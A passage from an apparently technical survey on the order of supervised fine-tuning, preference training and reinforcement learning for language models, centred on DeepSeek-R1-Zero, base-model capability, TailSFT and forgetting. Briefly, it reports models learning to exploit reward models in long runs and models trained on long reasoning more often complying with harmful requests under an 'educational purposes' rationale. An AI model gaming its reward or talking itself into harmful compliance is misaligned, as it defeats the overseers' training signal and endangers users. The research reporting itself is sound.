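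*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) supports part of the argument with separate mathematics. In its example, the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model fitted to use few features can reach about $(k\log d)/n$. If 5 of 1,000 features matter, the numerators are 1,000 and about 35, so ignoring constants, DPO would need almost 30 times as many comparisons to reach the same error.

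RLHF's separate reward model doesn't always make it better than DPO. Shi and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true preferences but the language model can't represent the best policy. If the reward model is the limitation instead, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. The second case matters in practice because reward models can be much smaller than the language models they train. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter language model.

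### Which results bear on the order?

DAgger's design illustrates one reason to imitate first. Ross and colleagues usually begin with the expert's runs so that they don't have to specify an initial policy. In later rounds, they can let the expert take some of the actions during data collection. They recommend this because an early learner may make many mistakes and reach states that will be irrelevant once it improves, so corrections there are of little lasting use. In the Mario experiment, the expert's help slightly increased the average distance travelled, from 2,980 to 3,030. They suggest that the unaided early learner had filled the dataset with examples of Mario stuck in one place. Asking people to rank a base model's responses would waste their judgements in a similar way if the model answered questions with more questions. However, DAgger keeps the original demonstrations in its training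 data throughout, so it isn't evidence for abandoning imitation after the first stage.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to match its demonstrator, which is a reason to do preference training last. The SFT loss is lowest when the model matches the demonstrator, wherever training began. Running SFT to completion after reinforcement learning would therefore pull an improved model back to the demonstrator's level on the prompts in the demonstrations. RLHF instead starts from the reference policy and makes its higher-scoring answers more likely. Actual SFT runs usually stop well short of a perfect match, so theory alone can't predict how much of an earlier improvement they would erase.

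The case for putting SFT before the judge depends on coverage, because even a good judge can't reinforce answers that the model never samples. Neither the log-loss guarantee nor the generation-verification gap settles the order. The guarantee concerns the number of demonstrations that imitation needs, and it applies to whichever model has the lowest loss, regardless of earlier training. The gap explains why a judge can help, but Swamy and colleagues started every run from an SFT model rather than a base model.

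## When can reinforcement learning start without demonstrations?

Several groups have trained strong reasoning models by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Their results are the best evidence against the usual order. Most of these results come from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and from base models whose pretraining data already included many worked solutions.

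### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The team started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They deliberately skipped SFT because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit the strategies the model could discover.

A short template replaced demonstrations. It presented the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before answering, and specified tags to enclose the reasoning and the answer. The user's question followed, and the model continued from there.

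The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for using the tags. A program checked the result by comparing it with a known answer or, for code, by running it against a set of tests. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that language models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

GRPO sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.001), and the team replaced the reference policy with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to keep the final model close to the base model.

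During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per problem. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model wrote much longer answers, and more often checked its work and tried alternative approaches. Some of the extra length may come from the training algorithm, GRPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, so a long wrong answer incurs a smaller penalty per token than a short one.

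R1-Zero was a poor assistant, however. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the main languages of its pretraining text. It was also weak at writing and at open-ended questions. Much of this came from the reward, which gave a correct answer the same credit whether or not anyone could follow the reasoning.

### Why DeepSeek brought demonstrations back

To fix these problems, DeepSeek trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, from the same base in four stages:

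1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand cold-start demonstrations.
2. Reinforcement learning with the rule-based rewards and a language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. This reward made the model slightly less accurate but easier to read.
3. A second round of SFT on about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others, such as writing, factual questions and translation. For the reasoning samples, the team drew several answers per question from the model after stage 2 and kept the correct, readable ones.
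4. A final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Reward models for helpfulness and safety contributed only in the last 400 steps, because longer training on the preference reward could lead the model to exploit it.

DeepSeek built the cold-start data for R1 from solutions sampled from R1-Zero. The team discarded those that were wrong or unreadable and had people rewrite some of the rest in a natural first-person style. A language model then rewrote more solutions in that style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek describes its motive for the cold start as mainly "product-driven". The demonstrations therefore taught R1 to present reasoning that R1-Zero had found by reinforcement learning.

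*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores after every stage. R1-Zero, in the first column, is a separate model.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Cold-start SFT | First RL | Second SFT | Final RL (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese competition mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
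| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (precise instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

After the cold start alone, the model followed instructions far better than R1-Zero and scored twice as high on chat. It was worse at mathematics, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of demonstrations, but it still scored 59.0% on AIME, far above the 15.6% at which R1-Zero began. A few thousand examples taught the base model much of the skill that R1-Zero had needed millions of attempts to acquire, but those examples depended on R1-Zero having made those attempts first.

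The first round of reinforcement learning added 15 points on AIME and almost nothing on instruction following. The second SFT round helped most with code editing. The final stage raised the chat score by more than 25 points but barely changed the mathematics scores.

The finished R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese competition and on graduate-level science. This fits DeepSeek's suspicion that human-style reasoning can constrain a model. The evidence is weak, though, because R1 was also trained with a language reward and a different mixture of data.

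### Does the reward have to be checkable?

Reinforcement learning can apparently start without SFT even when rewards are less reliable than the checker-based ones used for R1-Zero. Bhaskar and colleagues trained base models on ordinary chat requests with a learned reward model. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering, its average chat score rose from −28.7 to 15.6 without any demonstrations. Meta's assistant version of that model, which went through a much longer pipeline, scored 10.1 but remained better at general knowledge and following precise instructions.

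Even with a checker, success depends on the base model. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way on the same set of about 8,000 mathematics problems. Qwen improved on every kind of test, but Llama gained little and got worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It learned to begin with an empty answer box and then repeat itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens.

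Rules about format can also hinder training. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward for correctness alone with one that also subtracted a point when the final answer was not in the required box. With the stricter reward, Llama 3.1 8B wrote longer and longer answers and never learned to solve the problems. Many of its early answers were correct but in the wrong format, so the penalty discouraged answers that should have been reinforced. R1-Zero also had a format reward, but it started from a much stronger model.

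A checker's reward stays meaningful for longer than a reward model's. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards but limited R1's preference rewards to 400 steps. Reinforcement learning on a base model can start with a reward model, but the developer may have to stop much sooner.

### How capable must the base model be?

If a model never finds a correct answer, reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce. R1-Zero started well above that level. If it had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem, a group of 16 answers would contain a correct one 93% of the time. The true figure would be lower because real problems vary in difficulty.

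DeepSeek did not release all the details of its method (*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a 2025 survey), so other groups had to reconstruct it. Zeng and colleagues ran the widest test. They trained ten base models with GRPO, using about 8,000 problems for each and rewarding only correctness, and all ten improved. The table shows seven of them, with scores averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | Average before | Average after |
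|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21.2 | 75.0 | 5.3 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 79.2 | 10.6 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 28.4 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 29.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 78.6 | 92.0 | 27.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 36.7 | 49.5 | 12.1 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.2 | 91.7 | 40.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.9 | 95.9 | 45.9 | 61.9 |

The weaker models gained most on easy problems and remained poor at hard ones. The size of their gains also depends on how the starting point is measured. Wang and colleagues measured the untrained Llama 3.1 8B at 55.1% on GSM8K, instead of 39.7%, when the prompt included eight worked examples, so a prompt alone could have produced over a third of its improvement.

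Success also depended on matching the problems to the model. Mistral 7B collapsed on the hardest training set, where it rarely earned a reward, while Qwen2.5 7B did best on that set and learned least from the easy one. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) makes the general point that a problem's difficulty for training depends on the current model, and that SFT can supply abilities when reinforcement learning finds too few rewards.

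In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early in pretraining reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch, saved copies along the way, and applied reinforcement learning to each. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to about 18%. After 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

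The figures above describe only the runs that worked. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve at all, depending on the random seed. The SFT runs used just one solution per problem. When Bansal and colleagues used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT followed by reinforcement learning gave the best single-answer accuracy. On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning from the base model was less effective than SFT, and sampling more answers per problem didn't change that.

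Initial accuracy doesn't fully explain which models improve. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game where the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

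Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits first, and after reinforcement learning it matched or exceeded Qwen's performance. Examples that showed these habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Placeholder text of the same length did not help, which rules out longer answers as the explanation. In this experiment, the demonstrations helped by making useful ways of searching more common, so that reinforcement learning could select the attempts that succeeded.

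### What the model read in pretraining

A model may also pick up such habits during pretraining. Liu and colleagues gave base models 500 mathematics questions without a template. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every one, as an assistant would. Qwen's developers had included question-and-answer data in the pretraining of the mathematics versions, and Liu and colleagues suspect that those models trained on questions and answers joined as continuous text. They call the result "SFT-like".

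This affects how to interpret the gains that many replications report. On five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% with no template and 7.9% with R1-Zero's template, which seems to have disrupted a skill the model already had. Reinforcement learning raised the average to about 40% in either case. Someone who measured only with the template would report an improvement of 32 points, but about 25 of those points would only restore performance lost by adding the template.

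DeepSeek-V3-Base is a better test because it answered the fewest questions without a template. Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model. Yet before reinforcement learning, it already sometimes wrote "wait" or "Aha!" and reconsidered its solution. R1-Zero did this more often, but the answers in which it did so were not necessarily more accurate.

R1-Zero had no supervised stage, but its base model had probably been trained on many examples of an assistant answering questions. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the pretraining text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data. That text included a great deal of mathematics and code, with many reasoning traces, and some web pages contained large numbers of answers written by OpenAI's models.

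Experiments that change the pretraining text give stronger evidence than comparisons between finished models. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely improved Llama-3.2-3B until they continued its pretraining on mathematical web pages and then on questions joined with their answers. Gandhi and colleagues got the same model to match Qwen on Countdown by continuing its pretraining on mathematical text selected for its examples of checking and backtracking. Bansal and colleagues found that training on 10 billion more tokens of mathematics and reasoning increased the gain from reinforcement learning on hard problems. A model four times the size started with higher scores but gained no more than the smaller one.

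The quality of the text matters, but the studies differ on which text is good enough. Liu and colleagues had success with a collection called FineMath. Wang and colleagues used a version of FineMath on the same Llama model and got only marginal gains, and the model again fell into repetition. They got much better results with another collection. The two studies also used different prompts and different versions of GRPO, so the text may not be the only cause of the difference.

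Wang and colleagues brought Llama-3.2-3B level with Qwen2.5-3B by training it on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and then on 20 billion tokens of a richer mixture. In their best version, instructions with answers and long worked solutions made up 40% of that mixture, or about 8 billion tokens, compared with about 4.3 billion in the second SFT dataset for DeepSeek-R1. By that count, a "base" model ready for reinforcement learning had trained on more demonstration-like text than many supervised models do. Bansal and colleagues' model had also trained on such text, since its pretraining mixture included FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers.

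Pretraining text can also contain the test problems, and reinforcement learning may then only help a model recall them. Outsiders can check for this only when the pretraining data is public. It is public for the Olmo 3 models of Ettinger and colleagues, but not for Qwen, Llama or DeepSeek.

### Prompts and context distillation

A prompt can achieve some of the effect of SFT without changing any weights. If $c$ is a fixed introduction that describes a helpful assistant, reinforcement learning can start from $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid c,x)$ instead of $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$. The model then produces answers more often than further questions, so more samples can earn a reward. R1-Zero's template is one such prompt, and Liu and colleagues found that it made both the Llama and DeepSeek base models more likely to answer.

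How well a prompt works depends on how well the base model can follow it. Zeng and colleagues found that elaborate instructions made training unstable in models that followed instructions poorly, so they used simpler ones for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and the smallest Qwen models. A prompt also takes up space in every request, and the base model may follow it less closely as a conversation gets longer.

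Context distillation removes the prompt but keeps its effect. The developer trains the model to respond without the prompt as the original model, $\pi_0$, responds with it:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid c,x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big) = \text{constant} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid c,x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The constant doesn't depend on the weights being trained, and the remaining term is the SFT loss. Context distillation is therefore supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that the model wrote when given the prompt. Anthropic used it in its assistant research of 2021 and 2022. Instead of thousands of demonstrations, people wrote a few sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant for the prompt. The distilled model then became the starting point for preference training.

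The drawback of this approach is that the distilled model can at best match the prompted one, and in the InstructGPT study, raters scored a prompted GPT-3 below the supervised model.

### Do these cases remove the need for SFT?

One reading of R1-Zero is that reinforcement learning can start without demonstrations, at least for reasoning. R1-Zero needed no supervised model as its starting point or reference policy, and because a program checked its answers, people didn't have to compare them. It still became excellent at mathematics. On this view, demonstrations are optional, though they reduce the computation needed and make the output more pleasant to read.

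The other interpretation is that reinforcement learning still needs what demonstrations provide but gets it from other sources. The template casts the model as an assistant, the format reward trains it to use the right layout, and pretraining exposes it to worked solutions and habits such as checking. When one of these is missing, as in the small Llama models, reinforcement learning stalls, and demonstrations or similar text in pretraining can restart it.

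The evidence suggests that a separate SFT stage can be unnecessary, but that the model probably still needs training on text that resembles demonstrations. The experiments on Llama changed the text the model was trained on before reinforcement learning and kept the reinforcement learning much the same. How well the reinforcement learning worked depended on that text. A decisive test would need a capable base model that had never been trained on questions with answers, and none of these studies had one.

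*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) surveys agents that handle tasks with many steps, answering questions by searching the web and using other tools. About half of the projects skip the cold start (initial supervised training on demonstrations) for simplicity. The others report that it makes early training steadier and learning faster. The WebSailor team found it indispensable for their web agent because a model without it almost never completed a long series of searches, and so almost never earned a reward.

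These cases are weaker evidence about alignment than about mathematics. R1-Zero was not rewarded for helping users or refusing dangerous requests, and DeepSeek's stage-by-stage scores include no safety benchmark. The chat models of Bhaskar and colleagues are more relevant, and they were clearly better when training began with a supervised stage.

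## Can supervised training spoil the stage that follows?

Too much supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or SFT on the wrong data, can produce a model that scores well but then gains little from reinforcement learning. Some studies also attribute poor results on unfamiliar tasks and the loss of earlier skills to SFT, although both problems depend heavily on which answers the model imitates.

### How repetition narrows a model's answers

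Suppose a problem has eight good solutions and the base model gives each a probability of 1/8. If the training data contains only one of them, the SFT loss on that solution starts at log 8, or about 2.1, and reaches zero only when the model gives it every time. Each further pass over the data, called an epoch, shifts more probability to that solution from the other seven.

Reinforcement learning needs those alternative solutions because it compares several answers to the same prompt. If they together keep 10% of the probability, a group of 16 samples has an 81% chance of including at least one of them. If they keep only 1%, the chance is 15%. Losing them matters most on new problems where the demonstrated method fails and another would have worked.

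DPO can suffer too. Tunstall and colleagues found that if SFT lasted more than one epoch, longer DPO training made their chat model worse.

### Better scores before reinforcement, worse scores after

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the best model after SFT is also the best starting point for RLVR. The team trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then RLVR, tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks, and used over a million GPU hours. They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct and Qwen3 4B Base. The Llama and Mistral models already followed instructions, so for them this SFT was an extra stage that taught long mathematical reasoning.

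In one set of Llama runs, scores after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning. The two scores diverged most clearly when models trained repeatedly on the same data. Mistral's score after SFT kept rising for four epochs, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond two epochs of SFT. SFT raised Qwen3's score far above the base model's, but reinforcement learning then gave a worse result than it did without SFT.

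Some repetition helped. In most experiments, training for two epochs on half the examples gave better results than one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

Training on the shortest solutions also raised scores faster than training on a random selection, but led to significantly lower scores after reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues point out that short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so they are easy to learn but prepare it less well for harder reasoning. Training Qwen3 on the longest solutions, or on an equal mix of the longest and shortest, did improve its final result.

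### What predicts the final score?

Kang and colleagues found two better predictors than accuracy after SFT. One is the loss on demonstrations held out from training. With more epochs, this loss eventually rose sharply even while accuracy was still improving. That can happen because accuracy depends only on reaching the right result, whereas the loss also rises when the model gives very little probability to other people's ways of reaching it. A high held-out loss is therefore a sign that the model fits its training solutions too closely.

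The other predictor is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model gives $c$ correct answers out of $n$ to a problem, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. Kang and colleagues used $k = 64$ and $n = 256$.

Suppose model A always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while model B always solves 40% and solves the others one time in twenty. Model A scores higher on a single attempt, at 50% against 43%. But if each model gets 64 attempts per problem and needs only one correct answer (pass@64), model A stays at 50% and model B reaches about 98%. On the problems that model B usually gets wrong, 56% of groups of 16 answers contain a correct one to reinforce, while model A never produces a correct answer on the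 problems it fails.

The table shows how well each measure ranked the supervised models by their eventual scores. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering.

| What varied during SFT | Model | Accuracy after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
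| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different kinds of solutions, because it favours the model whose training data most resembles the held-out set. Chen and colleagues found that even within one dataset, a low loss doesn't guarantee good coverage. Pass@64 more directly measures the chance of finding a correct answer, but it requires at least 64 attempts per problem. The evidence for both measures comes from mathematics and GRPO, so it is weak evidence about preference training for chat.

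### Skipping answers the model has already learned

If SFT narrows a model by continuing to train on answers it already gives readily, one remedy is to stop training on them. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, do this with a small change to the usual procedure:

1. Before training, record the model's loss on every demonstration.
2. At each step, compute the current loss on the demonstrations in the batch and subtract the recorded value.
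3. Leave out a chosen fraction of the batch, namely the demonstrations whose loss has fallen most.
4. Update the model on the remaining demonstrations with the ordinary SFT loss.

The loss is logarithmic, so for answers of equal length, a rise in probability from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers it by the same amount as a rise from 0.003 to 0.006. A rule that instead dropped every answer above a fixed probability would push common and rare answers towards the same probability. TailSFT keeps more of the base model's estimates of how likely different answers are. It also avoids taking probability from rare answers to make familiar ones slightly more likely.

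Malladi and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, filtering by improvement can give coverage at least as good as standard SFT or filtering at any fixed threshold. Their proof assumes that the base model already ranks the correct answers sensibly and only needs to stop producing wrong ones. In a small experiment on finding routes through a graph, standard SFT had the lowest loss and the highest accuracy on one attempt, but all the filtering methods did better over eight attempts.

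The next experiments used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model, trained on one mathematics dataset and three programming datasets. TailSFT improved pass@16 in 15 of 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark. The largest gain, from 24% to 41%, was on predicting a program's output. Single-attempt accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others.

The next table shows single-attempt accuracy, in percent, before and after GRPO. MBPP+ is a programming benchmark, and the names in brackets are the SFT datasets.

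| Benchmark | Standard SFT | TailSFT | Standard SFT, then GRPO | TailSFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, hardest level | 24.8 | 25.2 | 57.7 | 60.3 |
| AIME 2022–2025 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| MBPP+ (BigCode) | 53.0 | 51.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 |
| MBPP+ (Magicoder) | 55.4 | 54.6 | 70.5 | 73.2 |
| MBPP+ (OpenCodeInstruct) | 58.3 | 55.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |

In all three programming comparisons, the TailSFT model was behind before reinforcement learning and ahead after it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because Malladi and colleagues changed the SFT method and kept the reinforcement learning the same. However, the gains are modest and come from a single base model.

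TailSFT doesn't always help, so the team looked for a way to predict when it would. They compared the base model with a standard SFT model on problems that the base model sometimes solved in 16 attempts. In the 11 cases where standard SFT had lost more coverage than it gained, TailSFT improved coverage in ten and left it almost unchanged in one. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes other methods with the same aim, several of which reweight individual tokens instead of dropping whole answers.

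### Does SFT memorize while reinforcement learning generalizes?

Narrow training may also make a model fail when the task changes. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* with an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that can read images. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Both test prompts stated the new rule.

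Chu and colleagues started every run with some SFT, then continued from the same checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computation. With text input, accuracy under the new card rule rose from 11.5% to 15.0% after reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% after more SFT. The share of correct navigation steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% after reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% after more SFT. The image versions showed the same pattern.

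In the card game, every attempt to run reinforcement learning without SFT failed, although the paper's title can suggest that SFT is best avoided. The base model wrote long, unstructured replies that the checker couldn't score. Reinforcement learning also couldn't correct a model after excessive SFT, because the model kept applying the old card rule.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) argues that unvarying prompts caused much of the failure. The experiments used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After SFT with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", a Qwen model never succeeded when the prompt replaced them with numbers or letters. But when the environment still accepted the old words despite the new prompt, the model succeeded 93% of the time. It could solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the instructions,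 which had been the same in every training example.

When Lin and colleagues varied the command names during training, success with unfamiliar names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%. With varied prompts alone, Qwen still scored only 7% on the card game with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations raised its score to 89%, compared with 80% for reinforcement learning.

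Training length is another possible cause. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 14B Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long solutions. After one epoch, the model had improved at mathematics, but some other skills had barely changed or had worsened. Over eight epochs, many of those skills recovered and passed their original level. With the same number of updates, the model scored 59.9% on graduate-level science questions after eight epochs on 2,500 examples, compared with 46.8% after one epoch on 20,000. The model clearly overfitted only when the team combined 16 epochs with a high, constant learning rate.

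Ren and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning afterwards, so their results don't contradict those of Kang and colleagues. A model can become better on its own through repetition while losing alternatives that a later stage could have used. Training on poor-quality solutions made the models worse at most tasks. Even with good data, training on long reasoning made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after they reasoned that an answer would be "for educational purposes". Removing the reasoning from the demonstrations made this decline in safety much smaller.

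The usual comparison also gives SFT less data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning, which sampled eight answers per mathematics problem, with ordinary SFT, which used one correct answer. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5 7B's average on other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8, and ordinary SFT did less well. SFT roughly matched reinforcement learning when trained on about 138,000 answers, as many as reinforcement learning had used. Some of these answers were incorrect, but incorrect answers may still contain useful steps. SFT on a mixture of answers, 90% from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from a stronger model, did better than reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of larger datasets to rare solution methods that smaller ones miss.

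### Why training on a model's own answers causes less forgetting

Besides affecting how well a model generalizes to related tasks, training can make it forget unrelated skills it already had. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. When both methods did similarly well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the old skills much better than SFT did, even without a KL penalty.

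The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. This explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. Changes in the weights predicted it much less well.

A task often has many correct answers, and some are much closer than others to what the model already does. Suppose a model $\pi_0$ answers correctly with probability $p$. The smallest change that makes it always correct is to remove the wrong answers and scale up the rest:

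$$q(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)}{p}\ \text{ for correct } y, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log\frac{1}{p}$$

If $p$ is 0.5, the divergence is about 0.7. If SFT instead teaches the model to always give one correct answer that initially had a probability of 0.01, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. Both models are always right, but SFT has moved the second much further. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest correct policy that the model can represent. Their theorem measures divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, though both directions predicted it well in the image experiment.

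Reinforcement learning preserves old skills better because it trains on the model's current answers (on-policy training), not because it also uses wrong answers. The team tested this by comparing four methods on the science questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, while a method that used fixed answers from elsewhere, including wrong ones, gave results similar to SFT.

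SFT can also avoid much of the forgetting if its demonstrations are close to the original model's answers. In the image experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the closest possible set of correct labels. SFT on answers from a reinforcement-trained model matched reinforcement learning's balance between learning and forgetting. Lin and colleagues also took their written reasoning from a reinforcement-trained model, as Hou and colleagues did for most of their best mixture. These results support SFT as a training method, but they don't show that it could have replaced the reinforcement learning that produced its data.

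### How much SFT is enough?

The best amount of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) depends on whether the model already has the skills that reinforcement learning will build on. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used SFT to teach separate skills and then reinforcement learning to combine them. The model had not learned the necessary patterns after 1,000 SFT steps, but reinforcement learning became far more effective after 2,000 and still worked well even after the model had fitted the demonstrations closely.

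*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) found the opposite pattern in an agent that navigates computer screens. Models were trained with SFT for one to five epochs before reinforcement learning. The one-epoch model began reinforcement learning with a lower reward than the others but learned faster and finished with the highest. One epoch was probably enough to teach the basic task, so more SFT mainly reduced exploration.

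The effect also depends on the base model. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, more SFT examples raised Mistral's score both after SFT and after the reinforcement learning that followed. With Qwen3, more examples raised the score after SFT but left the final score about the same. A likely reason is that Qwen3 had already learned much of the demonstrations' content in pretraining, as Liu and colleagues suspected of the earlier Qwen2.5 models.

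No fixed number of examples or epochs suits every model. Kang and colleagues recommend saving several SFT checkpoints and discarding any that have both lower accuracy and higher held-out loss than another. Developers can then rank the rest by pass@k and run the compute-intensive reinforcement stage only on the top-ranked checkpoints.

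## Do reversed, mixed or repeated stages work better?

The last stage of training can undo part of what an earlier one achieved, so some researchers have tried changing the standard order. They have alternated between SFT and preference training, merged the two into a single loss, and mixed demonstrations into reinforcement learning. There is some theoretical support for mixing, but in the most careful comparison on mathematics, ordinary SFT followed by reinforcement learning did better.

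### A proof that DPO followed by SFT can fall short

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, judge a model by a weighted sum of its two training losses:

$$f_\lambda(\theta) = \lambda\, f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda)\, f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

The weight on DPO is $\lambda$, between 0 and 1. They prove that for some datasets, running DPO and then SFT leaves this sum a fixed distance above its lowest possible value, no matter how long both stages run.

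The proof uses a toy model with a single weight $\theta$ and two prompts, each with two possible answers. DPO trains the model to prefer one answer to the first prompt, and SFT trains it to imitate one answer to the second. The losses are

$$f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \log\big(1+e^{\theta/2+5}\big), \qquad f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \log\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big)$$

DPO lowers $\theta$ to reduce its loss, while SFT raises it. The two datasets contain different prompts and don't contradict each other, but the model has only one weight to fit both. If the losses count equally, the best compromise is $\theta = -5$, where each is about 2.58. Running DPO first pushes $\theta$ far below $-5$, and the same number of SFT steps then brings it back up to zero or higher. At zero, the DPO loss is 5.01 and the SFT loss is 0.69, an average of 2.85. Longer training doesn't help, because each stage only moves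 $\theta$ further in its own direction.

The theorem shows that such datasets exist, but not that they are common. A real network has billions of weights and can often satisfy both objectives. The theorem also covers only DPO followed by SFT, not the standard order. This reversed order does occur in practice, whenever someone takes a released assistant that has already had preference training and fine-tunes it on demonstrations of a new task.

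### Alternating between the two losses

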